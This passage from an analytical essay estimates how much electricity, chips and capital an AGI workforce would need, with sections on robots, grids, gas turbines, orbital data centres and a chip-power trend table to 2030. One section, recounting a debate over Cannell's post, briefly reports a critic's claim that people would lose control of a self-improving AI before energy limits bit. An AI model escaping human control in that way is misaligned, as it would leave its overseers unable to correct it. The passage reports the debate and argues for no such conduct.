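The figures so far cover only computing. An AI that replaces a bricklayer also needs a machine to lift the bricks, and estimates of how much electricity such machines use vary widely.

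The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, uses $82 of electricity a year if it works eight hours a day. At the firm's price of 14 cents per kWh, that is about 590 kWh, or an average of 200 watts while it works. The G1 is the size of a child and works mostly in limited settings, so a robot that did heavy labour would probably use more. RethinkX, a think tank that expects robots and cheap solar power to transform the economy, assumes 10 kWh a day per robot in *How much electricity would a billion robots require* (2026), but does not specify how many hours the robot works. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that each robot uses about a kilowatt and works nearly all the time.

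| Robot | kWh a year for each | A billion robots | Three billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, eight hours a day (Wood Mackenzie) | 590 | 590 TWh (2%) | 1,760 TWh (6%) |
| 10 kWh a day (RethinkX) | 3,650 | 3,650 TWh (11%) | 10,950 TWh (34%) |
| 1 kilowatt all year (*The AI Industrial Explosion*) | 8,760 | 8,760 TWh (28%) | 26,280 TWh (83%) |

The percentages are shares of world generation in 2025. The figure of three billion humanoid robots is Bank of America's forecast for 2060, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026). The bank expects 62% of them to be in homes, where a robot that tidied up for an hour or two a day would use much less electricity than any of these estimates.

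Much of the difference between the rows comes from working hours. A robot that runs all year works more hours than four people, so an economy would need fewer robots than the workers they replace. Suppose half of the 3.6 billion people with jobs do mainly physical work, for 2,000 hours a year each. Robots would have to work 3.6 trillion hours a year to replace them. This would take 720 TWh, or 2% of world generation, at the G1's 200 watts, and 3,600 TWh, or 11%, at a kilowatt. The robots could therefore use about as much electricity as the AI that controls them.

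*The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that humanoid robots are also a cautious assumption. A delivery company replacing its drivers would buy self-driving vans instead of putting robots in the driving seats. Each van would use about the same energy as before, plus whatever its sensors and computers needed.

Industrial robots use much more electricity. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the 5 million now in operation use 78 TWh a year, or 15,600 kWh each, 27 times as much as a G1. These include heavy arms that may do the work of several people, so multiplying that figure by the number of human workers would greatly overstate the electricity needed. The firm forecasts that all robots will use 363 TWh in 2035, with industrial robots using nearly all of it. That is about 1% of what the world generates now, but one of the firm's directors calls power constraints "a real brake on robotic adoption",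 which may be true where a local grid is full.

### Factories and construction

*The AI Industrial Explosion* models an economy in which robots and computing replace all human labour. It uses official American figures on what each industry buys from the others to find the mix of industries that could grow fastest. Data centres make up only 0.5% of that economy's output, compared with 19.5% for construction, 17.1% for machinery and 1.4% for robot manufacturing. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth slows, but the economy still doubles in about two years.

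These shares measure output in dollars, not electricity, and they depend on the same assumption that servers run at their rated speed. But they suggest that an automated economy would use most of its energy to make steel, machines and buildings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If electricity use rose in proportion, the total would be over 300,000 TWh a year. An AI workforce as large as today's human workforce would use 1% of that at the break-even efficiency. If it also had to be ten times as large, it would use 10%.

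Some of this competition could begin early, as factories and vehicles switch from fuel to electricity. A tenth of today's generation may be harder for AI to obtain than its small share of a future economy would suggest.

### The energy that feeds people

Human workers use a lot of energy too, although little of it is metered electricity. *Energy* (2025), a summary from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, estimates that producing and delivering food takes about 30% of the world's available energy. About 70% of that is used after food leaves the farm, in steps such as processing, packaging, transport and storage. UN DESA's *Interlinkages Between Energy and Zero Hunger* (2026) also gives a figure of around 30% for the energy used to get food from farm to fork.

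Thirty percent of 655 exajoules is about 55,000 TWh a year, well over the world's total electricity generation. Divided among 8 billion people, that is an average of 780 watts each to supply a body that runs on 100 watts, including 20 for the brain. If the 30% refers to final rather than primary energy, the average is about 580 watts. Neither figure includes the sunlight that falls on the crops.

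An AI worker at the break-even would use 100 watts of electricity. Electricity is worth more than the same amount of energy in fuel, but even if only 40% of the food system's energy could be turned into electricity, it would supply 230 to 310 watts per person, two to three times what the AI worker needs. Replacing people with AI workers would not free any of this energy, because the people replaced would still need to eat.

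## How fast could electricity supply grow?

AI workers would need electricity on top of what people already use, so it matters how quickly supply can grow. World generation rose by more than 850 TWh, or about 2.7%, in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*. Solar power supplied most of the increase. PV Tech's *Global solar generation met three-quarters of new power demand in 2025* gives Ember's figure of 636 TWh for the growth in solar output, compared with growth of 479 TWh in 2024 and 331 TWh in 2023.

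If AI had received all of the new electricity, and each AI worker used 20 kWh per workday, the increase would have powered

850 billion kWh ÷ 5,000 kWh = 170 million more AI workers

If each AI worker used 6 kWh per workday, including training and research, the added electricity would have powered about 570 million of them. To match the human workforce, 3.6 billion AI workers would have to run on a tenth of the world's present generation. At this pace, generation grows by that much in less than four years.

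| One year's growth | TWh | AI workers at 20 kWh per workday | AI workers at 6 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| World generation, 2025 | 850 | 170 million | 570 million |
| China's demand, 2025 | 503 | 100 million | 340 million |
| United States' demand, 2026 (forecast) | about 90 | 18 million | 60 million |
| All data centres, 2025 | 70 | 14 million | 47 million |

Growth in electricity demand should speed up a little. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) forecasts that demand will rise by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, adding 2,100 TWh over the two years. Solar output should rise by around 600 TWh in each of those years, so its yearly increases would stop getting larger for a while.

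None of these figures is a maximum. Companies build power stations when they expect customers, so we can't tell from a year in which demand rose by 3% what the industry could have built if demand had risen by 6%.

### Getting power to the site

Total world generation can be a misleading measure of supply, because a data centre in Virginia can't run on new solar panels in Xinjiang. It needs power at its own site, at every hour, through a grid that may already have no spare capacity.

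Solar power makes it harder to supply electricity when it is needed. The extra 636 TWh averages 73 gigawatts over the year, but producing it took roughly 600 gigawatts of new panels, because panels produce nothing at night and little under heavy cloud. A gigawatt of panels therefore supports about an eighth of a gigawatt of steady demand on average, with batteries or other power stations needed to cover the dark hours.

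Location is a problem because data centres cluster near cities. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf 2026) reports that of the 21 large AI data centres American developers were building in mid-2026, all but two were within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. The country's largest grid, PJM, covers an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. In 2025 it failed to buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* in Works in Progress. The article argues that the usual debate over gas, nuclear and solar distracts from the problem of delivering power where customers need it. New power stations also have to wait to connect to the grid. The median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to the same article.

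A data centre takes only one or two years to build. The IEA's full report on energy and AI gives much longer waits for most of what it has to plug into:

| Item | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Transformers, which change the voltage of the supply | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Grid connections, in many places | up to 5 to 10 years |
| New transmission lines, in advanced economies | 4 to 8 years |
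| First small modular reactors | around 2030 |

The figure for transmission lines comes from the agency's 2025 report. Many of these waits overlap, since a company can order a transformer while it queues for a grid connection. But a company that starts today without a place in the queue could easily wait several years for electricity after its building is finished.

Morgan Stanley estimates that American data centres will need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and that supply will fall 70 gigawatts short, according to *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (刘, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua. Building power stations at the data centres would reduce the gap to 33 gigawatts. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports a similar warning about the grid from Goldman Sachs.

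A gap of 33 gigawatts would be very serious for the companies affected, but it is less than one percent of world generation, even if the missing data centres would have run at full power all year.

### Gas turbines beside the data centre

The most popular way around the queue is to burn natural gas on site. Developers plan to build more than 100 gigawatts of such plants, mostly in the United States. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts to be powering data centres by 2030.

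Reliability is one reason the plants are expensive. Data centres usually aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. A gas turbine is available only 85 to 95% of the time because it needs maintenance and sometimes breaks down. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre had ten 100-megawatt turbines, each available 90% of the time. If they failed independently, all ten would be available at once only 35% of the time. With 17 turbines, at least ten would be available 99.99% of the time, which is still below the target. The IEA calculates that on-site plants generally need 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses.

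A grid spreads its spare capacity over many customers, but a data centre that relies on its own plant has to pay for all the spare turbines. Electricity from such a plant costs about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour at 85% availability, compared with as little as $60 from the grid in Texas or Louisiana. Spare turbines also don't help if the plant's only gas pipeline fails.

AI adds a further difficulty because thousands of chips may start or stop a calculation together. The IEA cites a block of a training centre whose power use rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. Gas turbines derived from aircraft engines take around five minutes to reach full output after starting, so the site needs batteries to cover the difference.

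Gas turbines are also scarce. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 gigawatts a year, and orders rose 70% in 2025. Satellite images covering 50 gigawatts of planned on-site plants showed that construction had not begun on three-quarters of that capacity by February 2026. The IEA doubts that on-site gas will generally be faster than waiting for the grid.

Some companies have found faster substitutes. 刘 describes firms that turn engines from retired aircraft into generators, including xAI, which has installed eight in Mississippi. An analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy says these generators can get a data centre running in two years, and buyers care more about speed than cost or efficiency.

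### The United States and China

China's electricity demand rose by 503 TWh in 2025, slightly more than all the world's data centres used. The IEA expects Chinese demand to grow by 5.5% in 2026 and American demand by close to 2%, or about 90 TWh. Averaged over a year, the American increase is 10 gigawatts, compared with 57 gigawatts for China's in 2025.

The gap in capacity is even wider. China connected 429 gigawatts in 2024, ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst's figure quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal. Most of it was wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their rated power, so it could not supply 429 gigawatts of data centres. But China seems to have power to spare. Rui Ma, who founded the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centres and found that "people treated energy availability as a given", according to Fortune (2025).

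China has also tried to move electricity demand closer to the supply. Most of its people live in the east, but its western provinces have plentiful energy and a cooler climate, so in 2022 the government launched a programme to put data centres in the west. The Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America’s hidden arms race with China* calls the programme highly rational.

American electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year on average for two decades, according to an Anthropic policy paper. That slow growth mostly reflects how little extra power customers wanted. Still, an industry that has hardly grown for 20 years has fewer factories, trained workers and half-finished power lines than one that has grown quickly. Anthropic expects American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

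Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, projects that American AI data centres would grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030 and, at the same pace, to 500 by 2035. That is more electricity than all American customers now buy. The starting figure looks low, because Epoch AI counts 30 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide at the end of 2025 and the United States probably has a large part of it. If the starting figure were higher, the same growth rate would reach the limit of supply sooner.

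But 500 gigawatts used all year is 4,380 TWh, enough for nearly 880 million AI workers at 20 kWh per workday, or about five times the American workforce. Even if training and research took half of the power, the country would have far more AI workers than human ones before it reached Horton's limit. It could run short of power for further growth in the 2030s, but if AI were capable enough, it would already be running most of the economy by then.

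### Local opposition

People who live near a proposed data centre can stop it even where there is enough electricity. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition in the United States blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion, according to the IEA's full report. Residents worry about their electricity bills and the local environment.

A large new customer can lower or raise other customers' electricity bills. If the grid has spare capacity, the new customer helps pay for existing power stations and lines, which can lower prices for everyone. If the grid is nearly full, the utility has to build more, and other customers may pay part of the cost. Data centres make the second outcome more likely because they arrive quickly, are very large, and often ask for bigger connections than they use at first.

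Governments and regulators have also refused projects. The IEA reports that several jurisdictions have suspended new data centres while grid operators worked through a backlog of requests. Singapore began a pause in 2019 and has since invited proposals for another 200 megawatts of data centre capacity. In New Mexico, regulators held up a gas pipeline for a large data centre. In September 2026 Oracle, the data centre's customer, warned the developer that it would delay payment if the site wasn't ready in 2028.

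So far this opposition has mostly affected where and when companies build. It could become a national limit if enough places refused at once. More efficient chips would not necessarily satisfy the opponents, because a company might build the same campus and do more computing in it.

### Why power may be less of an obstacle

Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argues, contrary to Goldman Sachs, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. There are several good reasons to agree.

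The strongest reason to expect supply to grow quickly is how much AI companies can afford to pay for electricity. At $200 per megawatt-hour, roughly the price of power from on-site gas plants with less reliable turbines, an AI worker that used 20 kWh per workday would cost $4 a day in electricity. A person paid $25 an hour costs $200 for an eight-hour day. Even at several times that electricity price, the cost of power would have little effect on whether AI replaced that person.

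Delaying a data centre costs much more than paying a high price for electricity. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre loses about $10 billion in revenue for each quarter it is delayed. Paying $200 instead of $60 per megawatt-hour for that quarter would add about $300 million to the electricity bill. Huang has a reason to overstate the loss, since Nvidia sells the chips, but even a tenth of his figure would be about three times the extra cost of the electricity.

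However, high prices can't increase turbine production immediately. When factories are full, an AI company that pays more mainly moves ahead of other buyers, who then wait longer. That is enough to power early AGI, because AI needs only a small share of the equipment.

Flexible data centres could use some of the capacity that grids already have. Utilities build a grid for its busiest hours, such as hot summer evenings, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. If a data centre's operator agrees to reduce its use in those hours, the grid needs less new equipment to serve it, and the IEA recommends offering such customers faster connections. Suppose a one-gigawatt site had to go without grid power for 0.25% of the year, or 22 hours. If the interruptions each lasted an hour, a one-gigawatt-hour battery could cover each of them, and would cost $100 million at an assumed $100 per kWh. If all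 22 hours came in one cold spell, the battery would cost $2.2 billion, and it would probably be cheaper to run diesel generators or pause some of the work.

Data centres could run on solar panels and batteries without a grid connection. In a sunny place where panels average 20% of their rated power, one gigawatt of steady supply needs about five gigawatts of panels and perhaps 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries. If panels cost $1 per watt and batteries cost $100 per kilowatt-hour, the total is about $6.6 billion. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt, including its computers, so the power supply would add around 15%. The panels would cover roughly 100 square kilometres, and the site would still need some backup for cloudy weeks.

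AI workers can also work from almost anywhere with a good data connection, so many of their data centres could be built where power is available. Training is harder to spread out, but Epoch AI has outlined a ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch still expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

Recent construction supports the optimistic view. OpenAI's site in Abilene had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026 and 0.82 gigawatts of computing power in November. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. These sites may have used the easiest grid connections, so later ones could take longer. On current evidence, slow grids raise costs and change where projects are built, but they don't stop the growth of AI.

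### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to put data centres in space, where they would need no grid connection and have no neighbours. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100, and Google announced that it would launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. These projects are still tests and applications, far from a gigawatt of working capacity.

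Solar panels in a suitable orbit face the sun almost all the time and receive about 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with an average of perhaps 200 at a sunny site on the ground. At 25% efficiency, generating one gigawatt in orbit would require about 3 square kilometres of panels and very few batteries.

Cooling is harder because there is no air or water to carry the heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. A flat radiator at 27°C gives off at most about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a gigawatt would need more than one square kilometre of radiators. If the solar panels and radiators averaged 3 kg per square metre, together they would weigh about 12,000 tonnes. Launching them would cost $2.4 billion at $200 per kilogram, which Google thinks might be possible by the mid-2030s, or $24 billion at $2,000 per kilogram. That excludes the computers, which would be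 hard to repair. Orbital data centres might eventually compete with solar power on the ground, but they are unlikely to supply much of the electricity for early AGI.

### Power stations built by AI

All these growth rates are based on people building the power stations. If AI could direct robots to do the work, supply might grow much faster. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double about four years after AGI arrived, and again two years later. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, about seven times the rate in 2025. The first doubling would add nearly 32,000 TWh, enough for another 6.4 billion AI workers at 20 kWh per workday, although factories and robots would need much of it.

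Binder expects electricity to grow more slowly than the new automated industries at first because power stations need so much equipment. Solar panels show where the limit comes from. A panel has to repay the energy that went into making it, which takes roughly a year with current designs. If a solar-powered economy spent all its energy on making more panels, then

doubling time = payback time × ln 2 = 1 year × 0.69, or about 8 months

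If it spent only a tenth of its energy that way, doubling would take about seven years. This calculation leaves out the energy needed to build factories, cables and batteries. In Binder's estimate, which includes much more of the economy, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Lighter panels with shorter lives could generate the energy used to make them sooner, since much of the material in today's panels is there to help them survive decades outdoors.

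In a much lower forecast, the IEA calculates that economic growth caused by AI would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. The two estimates are about different kinds of AI. The IEA adds up productivity gains in particular tasks, mostly office work in rich countries, whereas Binder assumes machines can do every job needed to build more machines.

Binder's method is better suited to AGI, but its timetable is probably optimistic. It relies on American production data from 2017, which show how much steel and machinery a power station needs but not how long a county takes to approve one. Binder replies that construction would move to places that allowed it. World energy use took about a century to grow tenfold, so even a few years of growth at Binder's pace would be unprecedented.

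The first AI workers would have to run on the ordinary electricity supply, because they would need power before they could build anything.

### Sunlight and waste heat

A supply that kept doubling would eventually run out of room. Solar panels on 1% of the world's land would cover about 1.5 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mongolia. At an average of 40 watts per square metre, they would produce 60,000 gigawatts, or 16 to 17 times current world generation. That would power about 100 billion AI workers at 20 kWh per workday.

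Reaching that level requires about four doublings of generation. At the 2025 growth rate, that would take a century. If generation doubled in four years and then every two years, as Binder's estimate roughly suggests, it would take ten years.

Heat sets another limit, because nearly all the electricity people use ends up warming their surroundings. Solar panels add relatively little heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Nuclear power, fusion and electricity beamed down from space all bring new heat to the surface. The greenhouse gases people have emitted trap roughly 3 watts per square metre, or 1.5 million gigawatts over the whole Earth. A nuclear plant releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so generating 140 times the world's present electricity output this way would warm the planet about as much as those gases do. Even 14 times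 present output would cause a tenth of that warming, which would be a serious concern.

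## Would chips or money run short before electricity?

An AGI economy would need more power stations, more chips, and the money to pay for them. Any of these can slow growth by being expensive or scarce. A company can buy more of an expensive input if the work is worth the price, but paying more for a scarce one mainly takes it from another buyer, because new supply takes years to build.

An input can be scarce even if it makes up little of the total cost. Rasgon, an analyst at the investment research firm Bernstein, estimates in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* that the factory making the processors receives about $1.1 billion per gigawatt of data centre. That is 2.5 to 3% of the construction cost, but the data centre is useless without those processors. Electricity also makes up less than a tenth of the cost of AI computing, but a finished data centre earns nothing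 until it is connected to the grid.

### What a gigawatt of AI computing costs

Epoch AI estimates the total cost of a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200 systems at $8.5 billion a year. Most of that is the price of equipment and buildings, spread over their lifetimes, plus a return for investors. This annual charge is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks, and 13% for the building.

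The electricity bill follows from the model's inputs. The equipment runs at 71% of its capacity on average, and cooling and other building services add 14%:

1 gigawatt × 71% × 1.14 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 TWh a year

7.1 TWh × 8.34 cents per kWh = $590 million a year

Electricity is 7% of the total cost. If the computing equipment lasted three years, the total would rise to about $13 billion and electricity's share would fall to 4.5%. If it lasted seven years, the total would be $7 billion and electricity's share would be 8%.

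The May 2026 model's share was higher, at 12%, partly because Rasgon's electricity bill is based on a price of 15 cents per kWh. At Epoch AI's price, the same electricity would cost about $720 million a year instead of $1.3 billion.

Epoch AI's model covers only data centres that buy power from the grid. If the data centre in this example instead paid $200 per megawatt-hour for power from its own gas plant, electricity would make up 15% of its total cost, and that total would rise by only a tenth.

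### Electricity against wages

At 20 kWh per workday and 6 cents per kWh, an AI worker uses $1.20 of electricity a day. The computers cost far more. Dividing Epoch AI's $8.5 billion by 7.1 TWh gives a total cost of about $1.20 per kWh, so 20 kWh of computing costs about $24. (The two $1.20 figures match by coincidence.) A person paid $25 an hour costs $200 for the same eight-hour day.

If nothing else changed, the AI worker would cost less than that person until electricity reached almost $9 per kWh, more than a hundred times the price at Epoch AI's data centre.

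For badly paid work, AI can cost more than a person, but electricity is only a small part of that cost. An AI worker that costs $24 a day can't undercut someone who earns $10 a day, and free electricity would save less than $2. To compete, the AI would need cheaper chips or fewer tokens. A neuromorphic chip that used no electricity, but cost as much as an ordinary chip for the same computing, would make AI work only about 7% cheaper.

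### Who would lose the electricity

AI companies can afford to pay more for electricity than many other users can. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes around 14 kWh, and the metal sells for roughly $3, so at a little over 20 cents per kWh electricity would use up all of a smelter's revenue. Heavy industry would probably be the first to cut its use. Ostrovsky compares the 100 gigawatts that American AI might demand by 2030 with the 120 gigawatts that all American industry averaged in 2025.

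Households value their first few kWh a day far more than smelter operators do, and in many places regulators set household prices. Households are therefore more likely to face higher bills than blackouts. Poor households, and poor countries that import fuel or turbines, can least afford to pay more.

The evidence on prices is mixed so far. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found that American states with faster growth in demand tended to have lower average retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres are especially concentrated, often had smaller price rises than the country as a whole between 2020 and 2025. But companies may have chosen states with cheap electricity and spare capacity, so this doesn't prove that data centres kept prices down. Most of the period also came before the largest AI sites opened.

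In the first quarter of 2026, however, wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase, or 19 percentage points, to data centres. Some in the industry instead blame the grid operator's demand forecasts. They point to Texas, where prices rose about as much as the national average even though it also has many new data centres. Texas relies less on forecasts to set prices.

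*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that household bills need not rise and that regulators should speed up grid connections for every kind of project. That seems right, but faster connections won't help much in a region short of power stations.

Share prices suggest that investors see a shortage of equipment rather than of energy in general. The IEA found no broad rise in the value of energy companies that it could attribute to AI, because AI accounts for too small a share of the sector's sales. But the value of companies that make gas turbines and electrical equipment has become more closely tied to AI.

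### The argument under Cannell's post

Cannell's post on the brain's efficiency started a long argument about whether energy limits AI. He was mainly concerned with a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that it soon far exceeds human abilities. He argued that the world could not power enough graphics processors to do much more brain-like computing than human brains already do, and that neither power supply nor chip production can grow quickly.

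One critic replied that energy was less than 10% of the cost of computing, so designers could freely use more of it to make chips faster or cheaper to manufacture. In the critic's view, they didn't need to copy the brain, because an AGI only has to do the work, however much energy it uses.

Cannell answered that an AGI has to be cheaper than a person to be worth running, so it couldn't be 10,000 times less efficient than a brain. Epoch AI's cost model allows a rough check:

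| Power, compared with a 20-watt brain | Electricity per hour of work | All computing costs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times (2 kilowatts) | $0.17 | $2.40 |
| 1,000 times (20 kilowatts) | $1.70 | $24 |
| 10,000 times (200 kilowatts) | $17 | $240 |

He was right about 10,000, though mostly because of the chips. A machine using 1,000 times the brain's power could barely compete with someone paid $25 an hour. But 3.6 billion such machines, working human hours, would use 144,000 TWh a year, four and a half times what the world generates. An AI can be cheap enough to replace one worker and still use too much electricity to replace them all, so the critic's argument about cost doesn't refute Cannell's argument about the amount of electricity needed.

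Cannell's cost figures also make chips look scarcer than power. He allowed $2,000 a year for one agent's power and cooling, and $20,000 or more for renting its data-centre processors. (A kilowatt all year at Epoch AI's price would cost only about $730.) He thought an agent costing $20,000 would have little or no advantage over cheap manual labour and perhaps a tenfold advantage over programmers. If AGI appeared at once, demand would push up the price of processors until factories could make more.

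The two turned out to agree that the cost of energy would probably not hold back the first human-level AGI, which would run on ordinary chips. Cannell expected energy to make up a larger share of the cost later, as chips became cheaper or kept their value for longer. He also expected brain-like designs to keep improving after graphics processors stopped. The critic said he would not have objected if the post had put it that way.

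They still disagreed about takeoff. Another reader concluded from Cannell's figures that electricity would limit a self-improving AI to about a billion brain equivalents until it could build more power stations. The critic thought people would have lost control long before then. He pointed out that SpaceX's staff eat no more than the same number of schoolchildren but can do far more, so energy use is a poor measure of ability. This is a good objection to any attempt to predict an AI's power over people from its electricity use. It matters less for counting AI workers, where the amount of work is fixed in advance.

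### Chips and memory

For most of 2026, companies could not buy as many AI chips as they wanted. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a think-tank report from May, called chip production a binding constraint, meaning the one that sets the pace. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as exceeding supply. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of these chips.

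The worst shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The IEA expects this shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. According to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, the three big producers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had sold most of their 2026 supply by the spring.

AI companies cannot solve this by outbidding other customers, because they already buy most of the memory and packaging that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor manufacturing. If they took everything that other buyers still get, they could have about eight times as many processors but only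 about a tenth more memory and packaging, so further growth has to come from new factories.

The rental price of old chips is a sign of whether chips or electricity is scarcer. The Economist reported that the cost of renting an H100 had risen by around 30% since November 2025 because customers couldn't get newer chips. The H100 does much less work per unit of electricity than its successors. If power were scarce and new chips plentiful, companies would be unplugging H100s to free up power for newer chips.

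Chip supply is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Google's AI chip shipments through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Neuromorphic chips such as NorthPole might relieve the memory shortage, but a large model needs so many of them that using them would require much more chip manufacturing.

### Money

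The IEA puts capital spending by the largest technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by 75% in 2026. Five of them now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres this year.

In June, Epoch AI found that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies have to borrow any shortfall or raise it from investors, and the IEA warns that growth now depends on financial market sentiment.

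Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its example is Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion, including $34.5 billion for over a gigawatt of Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres.

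Anthropic leases the chips, and its payments repay the debt. If it stops paying, the lenders can claim the equipment, and Broadcom would cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion carries 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee, ranks behind the rest for repayment, and carries 8.5% interest.

That difference in interest matters about as much as the price of electricity. A company that borrows $30 billion for equipment and repays it in five equal yearly payments would pay about $7.1 billion a year at 5.75% and about $7.6 billion at 8.5%. The extra $500 million a year is close to the entire electricity bill of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centre.

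In the Anthropic case, lenders were willing in early 2026, but they may not always be. Broadcom and Google, which guarantees rent on the data centres, both profit from the chips they help to finance. A slump in AI would cut their sales just as their guarantees fell due. The Information describes capital, not computing, as the main bottleneck, but it does so when introducing a panel of executives whose companies have to raise a lot of capital.

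AGI would make money less likely to run short. At 20 kWh per workday, a one-gigawatt data centre could run 1.4 million AI workers. If customers paid $200 a day for each, the data centre would earn $71 billion a year against costs of $8.5 billion, and lenders would be eager to finance more. Competition would lower the price, perhaps close to the $24 a day that the computing costs, but only after AI companies had built many more data centres. Money is most likely to run short if AI stops improving before it can do enough paid work.

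### Which runs short first

Epoch AI's estimate that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need 30 gigawatts is a reasonable starting point, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that some delivered chips are not yet running. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Chips become about 40% more efficient each year, so the power that new chips need grows more slowly:

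2.5 ÷ 1.4 = 1.8-fold a year

The stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. If the same rate of improvement held, about 16 of the 30 gigawatts were new that year. The table continues the trend under three assumptions: chips run at 71% of capacity, each gigawatt costs $35 billion to build, and an AI worker always uses 20 kWh per workday.

| Year | Gigawatts added | Total at year-end | Share of 2025 world generation | AI workers | Cost of the year's additions |
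|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 | 30 | 0.6% | 37 million | $0.6 trillion |
| 2026 | 29 | 59 | 1.1% | 73 million | $1.0 trillion |
| 2027 | 51 | 110 | 2.1% | 136 million | $1.8 trillion |
| 2028 | 91 | 201 | 3.9% | 250 million | $3.2 trillion |
| 2029 | 163 | 363 | 7.1% | 450 million | $5.7 trillion |
| 2030 | 290 | 654 | 13% | 810 million | $10 trillion |

The 2026 cost is close to Carnegie's figure for actual spending, which suggests the method is roughly right. The later rows are calculations rather than forecasts. They also understate the number of AI workers, because more efficient chips would lower the 20 kWh figure. Based on the agent benchmark from Artificial Analysis, 59 gigawatts would run about 60 million coding agents at once on Nvidia's older H200 systems, but 1.4 billion on its GB300.

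If AGI arrived at the end of 2026, chips would run short before electricity. A tenth of the world's electricity could power nearly nine times as many chips as exist, and that ratio holds however much electricity each AI worker uses. The memory shortage makes chips the most likely limit through 2027 as well, although in parts of the United States a company may get its chips before its grid connection.

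Money is the next constraint. Keeping to the trend in 2028 would cost $3.2 trillion, more than three times what the world is spending this year, and lenders would want to see AI earning a good part of that sum.

Total electricity generation would become a serious limit around 2029. The chips added that year would need about 1,000 TWh, more than the increase in world generation in 2025. They would also cost $5.7 trillion, about 17% of America's current GDP. Companies could hardly raise that much unless AI was already doing a large amount of paid work.
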